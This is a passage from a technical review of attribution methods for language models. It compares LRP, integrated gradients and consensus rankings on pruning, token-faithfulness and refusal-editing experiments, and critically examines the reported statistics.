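LRP and IG differ from each other more than the three gradient-based edge scores do, so there is more reason to expect a gain. These are the perplexities after removing the lowest-ranked 30% of neuron rows:

| Model | LRP | IG | Consensus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 830 | 98 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 724 | 229 | 187 |
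| Gemma-3-12B | 514 | 135 | 141 |

Consensus-2 was best on four models and slightly behind IG on Gemma-3-12B. Its lead was largest on the two small models, where neither single method was far better than the other. Removing rows badly damaged all these models, which had perplexities between 10.6 and 19.0 when intact. On the eight standard tasks, Consensus-2 had the highest mean accuracy of the three methods on three of the five models. Its largest gains over the better single method were on LLaMA-3.2-3B (0.341, against 0.286 for IG and 0.614 for the intact model) and Gemma-3-12B (0.503, against 0.462 for IG and 0.692 for the intact model).

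Consensus-2's perplexity also changes less than IG's when the calibration text changes. When Eswar and colleagues computed the scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B on C4 web pages instead of WikiText, Consensus-2's perplexity rose from 66 to 85, while IG's doubled, even though the set of removed rows changed slightly more for Consensus-2 than for IG. This would be expected if part of IG's error comes from the choice of calibration text and LRP does not fully share that error.

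### Which part of the method produces the gain

Averaging changes several things at once, including how many rows each layer loses. Eswar and colleagues therefore compared Consensus-2 with six other ways of choosing rows, starting from the lowest and highest 30% of each ranking. The table gives perplexities for least-relevant-first removal before the slash and for most-relevant-first removal, where "low" becomes "high", after it.

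| Rows removed | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus-2 | 66 / 1.5 million | 187 / 28 million |
| LRP averaged with shuffled IG ranks | 119 / 2.0 million | 276 / 41 million |
| Random rows, same number per layer as LRP | 459 / 0.49 million | 649 / 35 million |
| Random rows, same number per layer as IG | 1,301 / 0.48 million | 3,239 / 26 million |
| Rows that both methods rank low | 10.7 / 1.4 million | 20.9 / 0.16 million |
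| Rows that only LRP ranks low | 28.0 / 3.3 million | 63 / 59 million |
| Rows that only IG ranks low | 28.3 / 1.9 million | 42 / 16 million |

The layer-matched controls test whether taking rows from the right layers is enough. It is not enough for IG, whose own rows give 98 on LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 1,301 for random rows in the same layers. For LRP, random rows in the same layers do better than its own rows, with 459 against 830 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 649 against 724 on Qwen3-8B. At this fraction, LRP's large advantage over a fully random ranking seems to come from how it spreads the removals across layers rather than which rows it picks within them.

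The shuffled control keeps LRP's ranking but replaces IG's with a random order. Its perplexity of 119 is worse than Consensus-2's 66, so the real IG ranks contribute information. But 119 is also seven times better than LRP alone. The random order contains no information about the rows and only loosens LRP's order, so that about 38% of the rows removed come from outside LRP's lowest 30%. This loosening therefore accounts for much of Consensus-2's improvement over LRP, but not for its improvement over IG, which scores 98 alone. A control that keeps IG's ranking and shuffles LRP's would test that improvement more directly, but the audit does not include one.

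On Qwen3-8B, the shuffled control beats Consensus-2 in most-relevant-first removal, with a perplexity of 41 million against 28 million. Eswar and colleagues infer that rank averaging is not the source of the gain on that model. However, Qwen3-8B has about 152,000 vocabulary entries, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of about 152,000. Both results are far worse than that, which makes the difference between them hard to interpret. The same problem affects the result for the rows that both methods rank high. Eswar and colleagues call its perplexity of 159,000 a catastrophic loss compared with 28 million, but a model at that level is already about as uninformative as an even guess.

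### Comparing sets of equal size

The shuffled and layer-matched controls remove 30% of the rows, as Consensus-2 does. The last three variants cannot, by their definitions, unless the two methods agree completely or not at all. If two lists each contain 30% of the rows and have a Jaccard overlap J, the share of rows in both lists is

0.6 · J / (1 + J)

The overlap is close to 0.5 on both models, so the two lists share about 20% of all rows, and each has about 10% to itself. The number of rows that Consensus-2 takes from both lists confirms this for LLaMA-3.1-8B, since 65.9% of its 30% is 19.8%. A fair comparison uses Consensus-2 at the same fractions:

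| Rows removed | Approximate share | LLaMA-3.1-8B: variant / Consensus-2 | Qwen3-8B: variant / Consensus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rank low | 20% | 10.7 / 30.0 | 20.9 / 69.1 |
| Only LRP ranks low | 10% | 28.0 / 16.2 | 63.1 / 28.8 |
| Only IG ranks low | 10% | 28.3 / 16.2 | 41.7 / 28.8 |

Eswar and colleagues conclude that the rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger signal than the rows on which they agree, because the rows that only LRP picks beat Consensus-2 in both removal orders on both models. In least-relevant-first removal, however, the LRP-only set contains about 10% of the rows and the Consensus-2 set about 30%, and the result reverses when the sets are the same size. The disputed rows are still much safer to remove than a random 10%, which gives a perplexity of about 40,000 on LLaMA-3.1-8B. A low rank from one method alone is therefore informative, though less so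 than a low rank from both.

Removing the most relevant rows first does not support the claim either. If the two methods' top lists overlap about as much as their bottom lists, the right comparison is again with Consensus-2 at 10%. Removing the rows that only LRP ranks high then does more damage than Consensus-2 on LLaMA-3.1-8B (3.3 million against 2.2 million) but less on Qwen3-8B (59 million against 171 million).

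The sizes themselves are uncertain, because Eswar and colleagues do not report how many rows these three variants removed. Two of the LLaMA-3.1-8B results are hard to reconcile with the definitions:

- At least 5.2% of all rows are in the lowest 10% of both methods, so their average rank, as a fraction of N, is at most 0.10. Every row in Consensus-2's lowest 5% must then also average 0.10 or less, which means that neither method ranks it above 0.20. That 5% therefore lies entirely within the rows that both methods put in their lowest 30%. Removing it gives a perplexity of 12.6, yet removing the whole shared set, about four times as many rows, gives 10.7, almost the same as the intact model's 10.6.
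- LRP's lowest 30% consists of the shared rows plus the rows that only LRP ranks low. Removing the first group gives 10.7 and removing the second gives 28.0, but removing both gives 830.

Both results are possible, since rows interact and zeroing one can offset the loss of another. A simpler explanation is that the variants removed fewer rows than their definitions imply. At 10.7, the figure is the lowest for any 30% setting in the audit, but it is weak evidence for agreement until someone repeats the test with known row counts.

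### What agreement can and cannot show

If LRP and IG both rank a row low, the low rank is unlikely to come from an error that only one of them makes, such as a coarse integration step or an arbitrary order of multiplication. They can still share errors, because AttnLRP is a modified gradient method and both methods in the audit compute scores from the same next-token loss on the same 128 samples. For example, both can give a low rank to a row that matters only for text missing from those samples.

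IG and LRP can also produce the same wrong ranking for a fully known function. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), IG wrongly ranks x2 as expendable. If a network computes this function as x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), LRP gives the same scores as IG, because LRP's basic rule is equivalent to input times gradient in such networks. Averaging the two rankings then repeats the error.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that averaging the scores from M independently trained models divides their variance by M. Two methods applied to one model are not independent in this way, and adding more gradient-based methods would not remove an error they all share.

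Disagreement does not always mean that a method is wrong. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue from simulations on tabular data that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects against different reference values, and so measure different quantities. In the running example, CP-LRP takes x1 as given and IG does not, so averaging their ranks mixes two different quantities.

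Two methods can also choose different rows and both succeed. In the refusal experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 1% of rows ranked by LRP and by IG overlapped by only about 5%, yet removing rows chosen by either method made the model refuse more harmful requests. Consensus-2 reached a refusal rate of 0.95 for requests about crime, compared with 0.91 for LRP and 0.84 for IG. For legal requests it reached only 0.38, compared with 0.48 for LRP and 0.54 for IG. Eswar and colleagues tuned the number of removed rows separately for each method and category, so these differences do not come from the rankings alone.

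## Whether the methods pick the same tokens and neurons

In the refusal experiment, LRP and IG chose mostly different rows, and both choices worked. Eswar and colleagues' audit directly measures how often the methods agree on neuron rows more generally. The evidence on tokens is less complete. No study seems to have ranked a prompt's tokens with all four of IG, LRP, mean activation and a consensus ranking, so we have to compare the methods using studies that each cover only some of them.

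### Tokens with a known right answer

For most prompts, nobody knows which tokens a model relied on. Subject-verb agreement is a partial exception, because grammar determines which token the model should use. After "The letters from the lawyer", the verb should be "are" because the subject, "letters", is plural. A model that followed the nearest noun, "lawyer", would choose "is".

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, built a test of this kind from about 29,000 samples of real text. For each sample, they computed token scores for the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form. They then checked whether the scores pointed to the subject, using only the samples where the model chose the right form.

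The table gives the share of samples in which the two highest-scored tokens included part of the subject. The method that Arras and colleagues call LRP treats attention weights as constants, so it appears here as CP-LRP. ALTI-Logit, a related method, divides the logit among the tokens by following the attention blocks but does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward blocks.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
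|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Input times gradient | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |

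On the Llama models, AttnLRP found the subject far more often than any other method. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit did best and CP-LRP was ahead of AttnLRP. The gradient norm was barely better than chance on Llama but tied with AttnLRP on BERT-base. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the order changes between models that share most of their components. A method's good result on one model family is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

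The gap between the two LRP variants also depends on the task. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applied both to 60 mistakes that language models made on realistic benchmarks. With either variant, masking an average of about two top-ranked tokens was enough to change the model's wrong answer.

Finding the subject is easier than separating it from the other tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP placed 39% of its positive relevance on the subject, three times the chance level of 13%, but most of the relevance still went to other tokens. Arras and colleagues also checked whether scores were positive for the subject and zero or negative for everything else. On this model, AttnLRP got 38% of tokens right, while random guessing would get 50%.

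This may be partly because other words can provide the same evidence. In "These letters", the word "These" also indicates that the noun is plural. A method that credits "These" scores lower on this test even if the model used that word. The test therefore measures agreement with grammar, which is a better guide to the model's behaviour here than in most tasks, but an imperfect one.

Scores also depend on how the benchmark is labeled. An earlier benchmark of ALTI-Logit marked the first subject in a sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to a different one. Correcting the labels raised the method's average reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81 (the score is 1 if the labeled subject ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second, and so on).

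Arras and colleagues left out IG, arguing that in normal use there is no known correct answer to tune its reference input and number of steps against. Evidence about what IG picks in text therefore has to come from other work.

### Which positions gradient methods favour

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) applied IG to much longer prompts, mainly to find out which words help a language model's internal activations predict the brain activity of people reading a story. For comparison, they scored how much each word mattered when the same models predicted the next word.

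Their main input was a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, with contexts of up to about 740 words. They used five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and repeated the main analyses on two more, the larger with 7 billion. They ran IG with 20 steps from a zero reference. They also repeated the work with input times gradient and with SmoothGrad, which here averaged IG scores over five noisy copies of the input.

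For each next-word prediction, Proietti and colleagues took the smallest set of words that made up 60% of the total score. The distribution of these words had a sharp peak at the most recent words and a second peak at the very beginning of the context. With a 10% cutoff, nearly all the selected words were recent. The peak at the beginning looks more important in the plots than it is, because the plots show the share of words at each distance from the predicted word that made the set, and fewer prompts were long enough to reach the greatest distances.

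Two models broke the pattern, and in both cases the result depended on the method:

- Mamba-1.4B, which keeps a running memory of the text instead of using attention, had no clear peak at the beginning under IG. The peak appeared under input times gradient and SmoothGrad.
- Llama-3.2-1B had a series of separate peaks across the context under IG and input times gradient. They disappeared under SmoothGrad, with shorter contexts, and on a second set of stories.

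Someone using only IG could have concluded that Mamba doesn't use the start of a text or that Llama uses only words spaced at intervals. Replacing the top-ranked words raised the models' loss much more than replacing random words, so the selected words matter as a group. However, this check did not test the words at the beginning separately.

An example in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives some reason to distrust those early words. The word "Columbia" should have decided the prediction, but IG with a zero reference gave so much weight to early tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out. Partway along the path, the highest scores often went to function words such as "and". The paper attributes this to the path's unrealistic inputs, as Sanyal and Ren did. This is only one example, and it combines each token's scores with the L2 norm, which discards their signs.

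Other methods also tend to favour the start of a text. ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the start-of-text marker in the Llama examples of Arras and colleagues, and CP-LRP did the same in the Everest example of Achtibat and colleagues. Ranking by activation size also places the first token high, because that token has massive activations. Two methods can therefore agree on the first token for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

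The list of top tokens also changes with the output that the user chooses to explain. Proietti and colleagues compared the top words for next-word prediction with the top words for predicting brain activity, using the same model, text and method. For sets covering up to 10% of the total score, the Jaccard overlap was only about 0.1 to 0.2. Next-word prediction relied more on grammatical cues, while predicting brain activity relied more on meaning and story content. The list can also change with the model. *DMDIntel* (2026) lists top tokens from IG for a negative sentence and a hateful one, and these short lists differed between Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. If two studies report different top tokens, the cause may be the output or the model rather than the attribution method.

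### Agreement on neuron rows

The audit gives every method the same model, sample text and rows, which makes the comparison cleaner. These are the correlations between complete rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order:

| Pair | LLaMA-3.2-1B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP and IG | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| LRP and mean activation | −0.29 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| IG and mean activation | −0.35 | −0.44 | −0.43 |
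| Consensus-2 and either LRP or IG | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

LRP and IG agree fairly well, and both tend to rank rows with large outputs low. Consensus-2 correlates strongly with both, but mostly because it averages their rankings. If two rankings have a correlation of ρ, their average has a correlation of about √((1 + ρ)/2) with each of them, whether or not either ranking is any good. For ρ = 0.65 that gives 0.91, the figure in the table.

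*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found a similar grouping among 12 methods that rank training examples by their influence on a model's output. Methods of the same type, such as those based on gradients or on shared wording, showed high agreement, but methods of different types were not reliable substitutes for each other.

A correlation covers the whole ranking, while someone pruning a model only needs the bottom of it. The Jaccard overlap of two lists must be compared with the overlap that chance would produce. For two random lists that each contain a share p of the rows, the expected overlap is

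p / (2 − p)

which is 0.18 for p = 0.3. Eswar and colleagues report the overlaps of the lowest 30% separately for attention rows and feed-forward rows:

| Pair | LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention | LLaMA-3.1-8B, feed-forward | Qwen3-8B, attention | Qwen3-8B, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP and IG | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LRP and Consensus-2 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LRP and mean activation | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
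| Consensus-2 and mean activation | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| LRP and random | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

LRP and IG share about two thirds of the rows they select for removal, in both parts of the network and on both models. In most cases, mean activation's selection overlaps with theirs less than a random list does.

We can also use each method's overlap with the random list to estimate what share of the attention rows it removes. The random list contains about 30% of them. If a method's list contains a share q, the expected overlap is 0.3q / (0.3 + 0.7q), which we can solve for q. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, this gives about 24% for IG, 29% for LRP and 42% for mean activation. If the LRP and mean-activation lists were independent, about 42% of the attention rows on LRP's list would also be on mean activation's list. The actual figure is about 2%, so the attention rows that LRP ranks as most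 expendable are almost never the ones with small outputs.

On LLaMA-3.2-1B, the overlap between LRP and IG in the feed-forward rows rises only from 0.54 at 20% and 30% removal to 0.60 at 50%. Chance overlap rises more, from 0.11 at 20% to 0.33 at 50%, so the agreement beyond chance shrinks as the lists get longer.

The methods also differ in how they score blocks at different depths of the network. Eswar and colleagues averaged each method's scores within every block of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. LRP, IG and Consensus-2 gave higher scores to early and middle blocks. Weight magnitude and Wanda scores rose toward the output, and mean-activation scores were comparatively flat on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

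All rows are ranked together, so removing the rows ranked lowest by magnitude tends to remove more from early blocks, where any damage carries through all later blocks. This may be one reason magnitude does so badly. The choice of layers cannot fully explain IG's success, because removing random rows from the same layers did far worse than removing IG's selection.

### Refusal behaviour

LRP and IG agree much less when the target is narrower than general text prediction. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows by their role in whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, in five categories (hate, crime, adult content, medical and legal). They compared the top 1% of rows from each method and measured refusals after editing the model according to each ranking. The refusal rates below are averages over the five categories.

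| Model | Overlap of top 1%, range over categories | Refusal rate with LRP | Refusal rate with IG | Categories in which IG was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.035–0.051 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 4 of 5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.047–0.058 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 5 of 5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.041–0.059 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.030–0.049 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 2 of 5 |

Before editing, the two small LLaMA models and Qwen3-8B refused only about a fifth of these requests, so both methods had a large effect. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard overlap of 3% to 6% means that about 6 to 11 of every 100 rows on one list are also on the other. Eswar and colleagues describe it as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100, but Jaccard overlap divides by the number of distinct rows across both lists. Chance would give a Jaccard overlap of 0.5%, so the lists are related, but around nine tenths of the rows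 on each list are missing from the other.

The choice of rows affects the refusal rate. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the rows LRP selected gave average refusal rates between 0.50 and 0.93. Random rows, drawn from the same layers in the same numbers, gave rates between 0.003 and 0.27, depending on the category.

Changing the method can also alter the list more than changing the topic does. On Qwen3-8B, LRP's top rows for hate and for crime had an overlap of 0.445, while LRP's and IG's top rows for hate had an overlap of 0.049. A list presented as a model's "refusal neurons" therefore reflects the attribution method as well as the model.

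IG was clearly better than LRP on the two small models, but neither was clearly better on the two larger ones. Eswar and colleagues suggest that the better method selects rows where the model computes refusal. For hate on LLaMA-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's top rows are in the last third of the network, while 40% of IG's are in the first third. On Qwen3-8B, both methods favour early layers. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the results and did not independently locate where the model computes refusal. They also give the breakdown by layer only for the two larger models, although the difference between the methods was greatest on the small ones.

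On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the edited models also refused between 57% and 88% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from about 30%. A high refusal rate on harmful requests therefore does not mean that a method found rows that affect only those requests. On the same model, IG's result for adult content exceeded the limit on unwanted refusals that the other results had to meet, which makes its average look slightly better than it should.

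### Why two different rankings can both be right

Suppose that a model contains two parts that do the same job, and either is enough:

g = min(x1 + x2, 1), at (1, 1)

The output is 1, and it stays 1 if we zero either input but drops to 0 if we zero both. If one ranking puts x1 last and another puts x2 last, their bottom halves don't overlap, yet the model can do without the last input in either ranking. IG with a zero reference gives each input 0.5, so a tiny numerical difference could decide which comes last. The two rankings perform equally well whether we remove one input or both.

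Low overlap between LRP and IG therefore doesn't prove that either has failed. Redundancy of this kind would also explain why each method can remove a different tenth of a model's rows with moderate damage. Removing both lists together would test this directly. If the lists contain substitutes for each other, the damage should be much greater than the two separate results suggest. The audit does not include this test.

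Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal, too, is redundant, since many different sets of rows can produce it. But the same result could arise if a chat model has to complete several steps before it complies with a request, because breaking any one of them might produce a refusal. Similarly, two methods that pick different factors of a product x1·x2 both give a way to switch it off, but neither factor is a backup for the other, because the model needs both. Under either explanation, both rankings can be faithful in the sense that their rows have the expected effect. Someone who wants to know how the model works, however, needs to distinguish a chain of necessary steps from a set of spare copies.

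Tokens can also be redundant. *The Attribution Impossibility* ranked the tokens of ten sentences by the attention they received in ten copies of a model with slightly perturbed weights. For 88% of the 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, the order flipped in more than a tenth of comparisons. The figure was 14.5% when the copies differed only by a little additional training, which changed the weights much less. The paper attributes the instability to shared information, as in "very good", where both words convey the strength of the opinion. Attention is not one of the four methods compared here, but any method that must rank one such word above the other has the same problem.

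Like redundancy, different reference values can make methods disagree even when both are correct. In a simulation by Koenen and Wright, one feature has an average value of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. When the feature has its average value, it contributes 2 compared with zero but nothing compared with the average. These two results put the feature in very different places in a ranking.

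Redundancy in the model does not justify the choices of a method that has failed a removal test. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, mean activation and IG also select largely different rows, but removing the rows that mean activation ranks lowest does far more damage than removing those IG ranks lowest, so the two selections are not interchangeable.

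## How the methods score when tokens are removed

Two different token lists can both be faithful, so comparing the lists does not show which method is better. Jantsch and colleagues used removal tests to compare their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), with integrated gradients, input times gradient and several attention-based scores. LTP traces an output back to the tokens in one backward pass. They did not test mean activation or a consensus ranking.

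### Zeroing the top tokens, or all the others

Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they used three datasets:

- Known 1000 consists of short factual statements with the ending missing. They kept only those that the model completes correctly.
- SQuAD 2.0 pairs each question with a paragraph. They kept questions whose answer is in the paragraph and is at most two words long.
- IMDb consists of film reviews. They used 500 positive and 500 negative ones, each 200 to 500 characters long.

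The table gives the area under the curve of the correct token's probability as K grows, first for disruption (zeroing the top K tokens), where lower is better, and then for recovery (zeroing all the others), where higher is better. The total is recovery minus disruption.

| Ranking | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.2 / 22.8 / 8.6 | 50.6 / 52.4 / 1.8 | 84.4 / 85.9 / 1.5 |
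| Input times gradient | 12.6 / 21.3 / 8.7 | 34.1 / 63.2 / 29.2 | 82.7 / 84.3 / 1.7 |
| IG | 9.9 / 24.5 / 14.6 | 17.9 / 79.5 / 61.6 | 81.3 / 92.4 / 11.1 |
| Mean attention | 6.6 / 25.8 / 19.2 | 17.1 / 89.5 / 72.4 | 79.9 / 91.4 / 11.5 |
| LTP | 5.8 / 33.9 / 28.1 | 17.7 / 92.5 / 74.8 | 69.3 / 99.5 / 30.2 |

Mean attention is the average attention from the last position to each token. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to the mean-activation score.

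IG beats input times gradient on both measures in all three datasets. Since input times gradient is one-step IG, this is direct evidence that averaging the slope along a path improves token rankings.

A random order should score close to zero, but it scores 8.6 on Known 1000. This is probably because the recovery curve ends with the complete prompt and the disruption curve ends with an empty one, which matters when a prompt has few tokens. Input times gradient scores 8.7, so it is no better than chance on this dataset.

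Mean attention has a better total than IG on all three datasets, although it needs no gradients. On IMDb the two are almost tied, and IG preserves slightly more of the prediction when only its top tokens remain (92.4 against 91.4). These figures come from a single run, so a difference of one point on 1,000 reviews is weak evidence that IG is better on that measure.

### One decisive token or many

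A simple model makes the areas easier to interpret. Suppose that a passage has n tokens and the model needs exactly one of them. If a method ranks that token r-th, zeroing the top K tokens has no effect until K reaches r, when the probability drops sharply. The disruption area is then about r/n, and the recovery area about 1 − r/n. A random order places the token halfway down on average, so both areas are about 50%, close to the values in the random row for SQuAD.

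On this reading, IG ranks the decisive token about 18% of the way down the list according to its disruption score, and 20% according to its recovery score. For mean attention, the figures are 17% and 11%. In a passage of 150 tokens, 18% is 27th place.

However, two methods can have about the same area under the curve even when their curves have different shapes. For example, one method might always rank the decisive token 18% of the way down, while another might rank it first in 82% of passages and last in the rest. Only the second would help someone who reads just the top five tokens.

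In a film review, several words may each be enough to reveal the sentiment. If any one of k words is enough and we keep a random share q of the tokens, the chance of losing all k is (1 − q)^k. Averaged over q, that is 1/(k + 1), so the area for a random order is k/(k + 1). The random row for IMDb is about 85%, which corresponds to five or six such words if the model has no chance of being right without them. If the model can still guess and gives the right answer a probability of one half, 85% corresponds to only two or three words.

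When evidence is spread across several words like this, disruption is a harder test than recovery. A ranking needs only one sentiment word near the top to do well on recovery, but it needs nearly all of them there to do well on disruption. On IMDb, IG beats random by 6.5 points on recovery but by only 3.2 on disruption. This would happen if IG ranked some sentiment words high and others far down the list.

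LTP is well ahead on both measures, possibly because reviews often contain both positive and negative evidence. Jantsch and colleagues show a review that calls a film "superb" but complains that one scene was too short. A signed score can rank the complaint last, so that the model receives it last in the recovery test. Attention weights have no sign, so a complaint with large weights ranks high. However, IG scores are also signed, and IG does no better than mean attention on this dataset.

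In factual prompts, by contrast, the model often needs several tokens at once. For example, it needs both "capital" and "France" to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Removing either token is enough to disrupt the prediction, but recovering it requires both. This may explain why the attention in the last layer alone has the best disruption score on Known 1000 (5.3) but a recovery score of only 24.8, compared with 33.9 for LTP.

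Jantsch and colleagues group Known 1000 with SQuAD as tasks with localised evidence, and contrast both with IMDb. The IG results fit this grouping poorly. IG's total gain over the random baseline is 82% of LTP's on SQuAD, but only 31% on Known 1000 and 34% on IMDb. IG did well where one short span was enough, but much worse where the model needed a combination of tokens or where the evidence was spread over a review.

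### The same tests on other models

Jantsch and colleagues repeated parts of the comparison on five more models. The table gives the totals.

| Model and dataset | Random | Input times gradient | IG | Mean attention | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Known 1000 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 13.7 | 19.1 | 28.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SQuAD | 1.3 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 27.9 | 32.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, IMDb | −1.2 | −18.5 | 15.9 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
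| Qwen3-4B, Known 1000 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SQuAD | 1.1 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Known 1000 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 21.0 | 31.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Known 1000 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Mistral-7B, SQuAD | 0.1 | 4.8 | 47.3 | 55.2 | 62.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, Known 1000 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 18.2 |

IG beats input times gradient in all 12 comparisons, including the three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mean attention beats IG in every comparison except Mistral on Known 1000. The Mistral results also weaken the contrast between SQuAD and Known 1000, because for that model IG achieves about three quarters of LTP's gain on both datasets.

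IG does worst on the Qwen models. On SQuAD with Qwen3-4B, keeping its top tokens recovers no more of the prediction than keeping random ones (both score 50.0), while mean attention scores 91.6. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the comparison, IG scores slightly below random. Ye and colleagues also found in their in-context-learning tests that gradient-based methods performed worse on larger models, but Qwen3-4B is smaller than Mistral-7B, so size cannot fully explain the results. Integration error could also contribute, since paths that start at zero are hard to integrate in models with normalisation layers.

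On Llama-2-7B-Chat, mean attention also beats LTP on IMDb, so a score based on attention alone can do well even when the evidence is spread out. The result depends on the model as well as the task.

The totals can also hide the fact that different methods lead at different points on the curve. For example, Jantsch and colleagues ranked internal units of GPT-2 Large (attention heads and feed-forward neurons) instead of tokens, using LTP and attribution patching, and restored them starting with the highest-ranked. LTP recovered the original prediction with fewer units, but attribution patching later overtook it and had the larger recovery area on Known 1000, 230.7 against 191.1. (The areas can exceed 100 because a partly restored model can be more confident than the intact one.) Large sets make up most of the area, so the total favours attribution patching, even though LTP is better for finding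 the smallest set that works.

### What these results imply for LRP

LTP is nearly an LRP method, though none of the baselines is one. By default, LTP gives half the weight in each attention head to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. It splits gated feed-forward blocks equally between the gate and up factors, treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, and takes its softmax rule from Achtibat and colleagues. AttnLRP uses the same slopes, apart from details such as ε. The LTP column is therefore a reasonable stand-in for AttnLRP, and it beats IG in all 12 comparisons.

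Jantsch and colleagues also varied the weights, which allows a comparison between AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Putting all the weight on the values and the up factors gives the version of CP-LRP that holds the gate constant. On IMDb with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this lowered the total from 38.3 at the default setting to 27.4. Putting all the weight on queries, keys and gates instead lowered it to 6.5. The default setting scored 30.2 in the main comparison on the same model and dataset, so it is safer to compare numbers only within this experiment.

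AttnLRP also beat CP-LRP on IMDb in the 2024 tests by Achtibat and colleagues. A study by You and colleagues found CP-LRP slightly ahead on IMDb, but it used BERT, which has no gated blocks.

### How many tokens it takes to change a mistake

Someone debugging a model may care only about the few tokens behind one error. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* uses a masking test to study such tokens in 60 mistakes by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MATH, EvalPlus (coding) and GAIA2 (long tasks for AI agents). The researchers scored each token's contribution to the wrong token's logit minus the logit of a better alternative. They then masked tokens from the top of the ranking until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

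| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Mistakes changed | Share of total score on the top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% | 52% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% | 51% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% | 44% |

Both LRP variants clearly outperform the plain gradient. In one case, the model wrote a comma despite a prompt for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without commas. The gradient scored words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean" highest, while both LRP variants gave more weight to the words that state the no-comma rule.

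The gap between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is too small to matter much. It totals about 18 tokens over 60 mistakes, and a single difficult case could account for that. The variants may differ more on IMDb because the test there depends on the order of many tokens, while the test here usually stops after two. Average prompt length ranges from 54 tokens for IFEval to 12,374 for GAIA2, so two tokens can be a tiny fraction of the input.

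The researchers report these results as a "fix rate", but they count a mistake as fixed when the wrong token is no longer ranked first, even if the right token doesn't replace it. The comparison also doesn't test removing tokens in random order, so we don't know how many arbitrary tokens would have the same effect. The choice of mistakes probably raised the fix rate too. In the wider study, the researchers kept only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark, mainly because they required a replacement token that would lead to a correct answer. This favours mistakes that depend on a single choice.

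Masking is also a limited way to repair an answer. The most common problem in the wider study was that the model gave too little weight to relevant tokens, such as an instruction. Masking can remove whatever supports the wrong answer, but it cannot make the model give more weight to the instruction.

Replacing a token is sometimes more useful. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a token by comparing the probability of the whole response with its average probability over all possible replacements:

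score = log [ p(response | prompt) / Σ_w p(w | rest of prompt) · p(response | prompt with w) ]

Here w ranges over the vocabulary, and replacements that fit the surrounding text get more weight. A negative score means the response would be more likely, on average, with a different token in that position.

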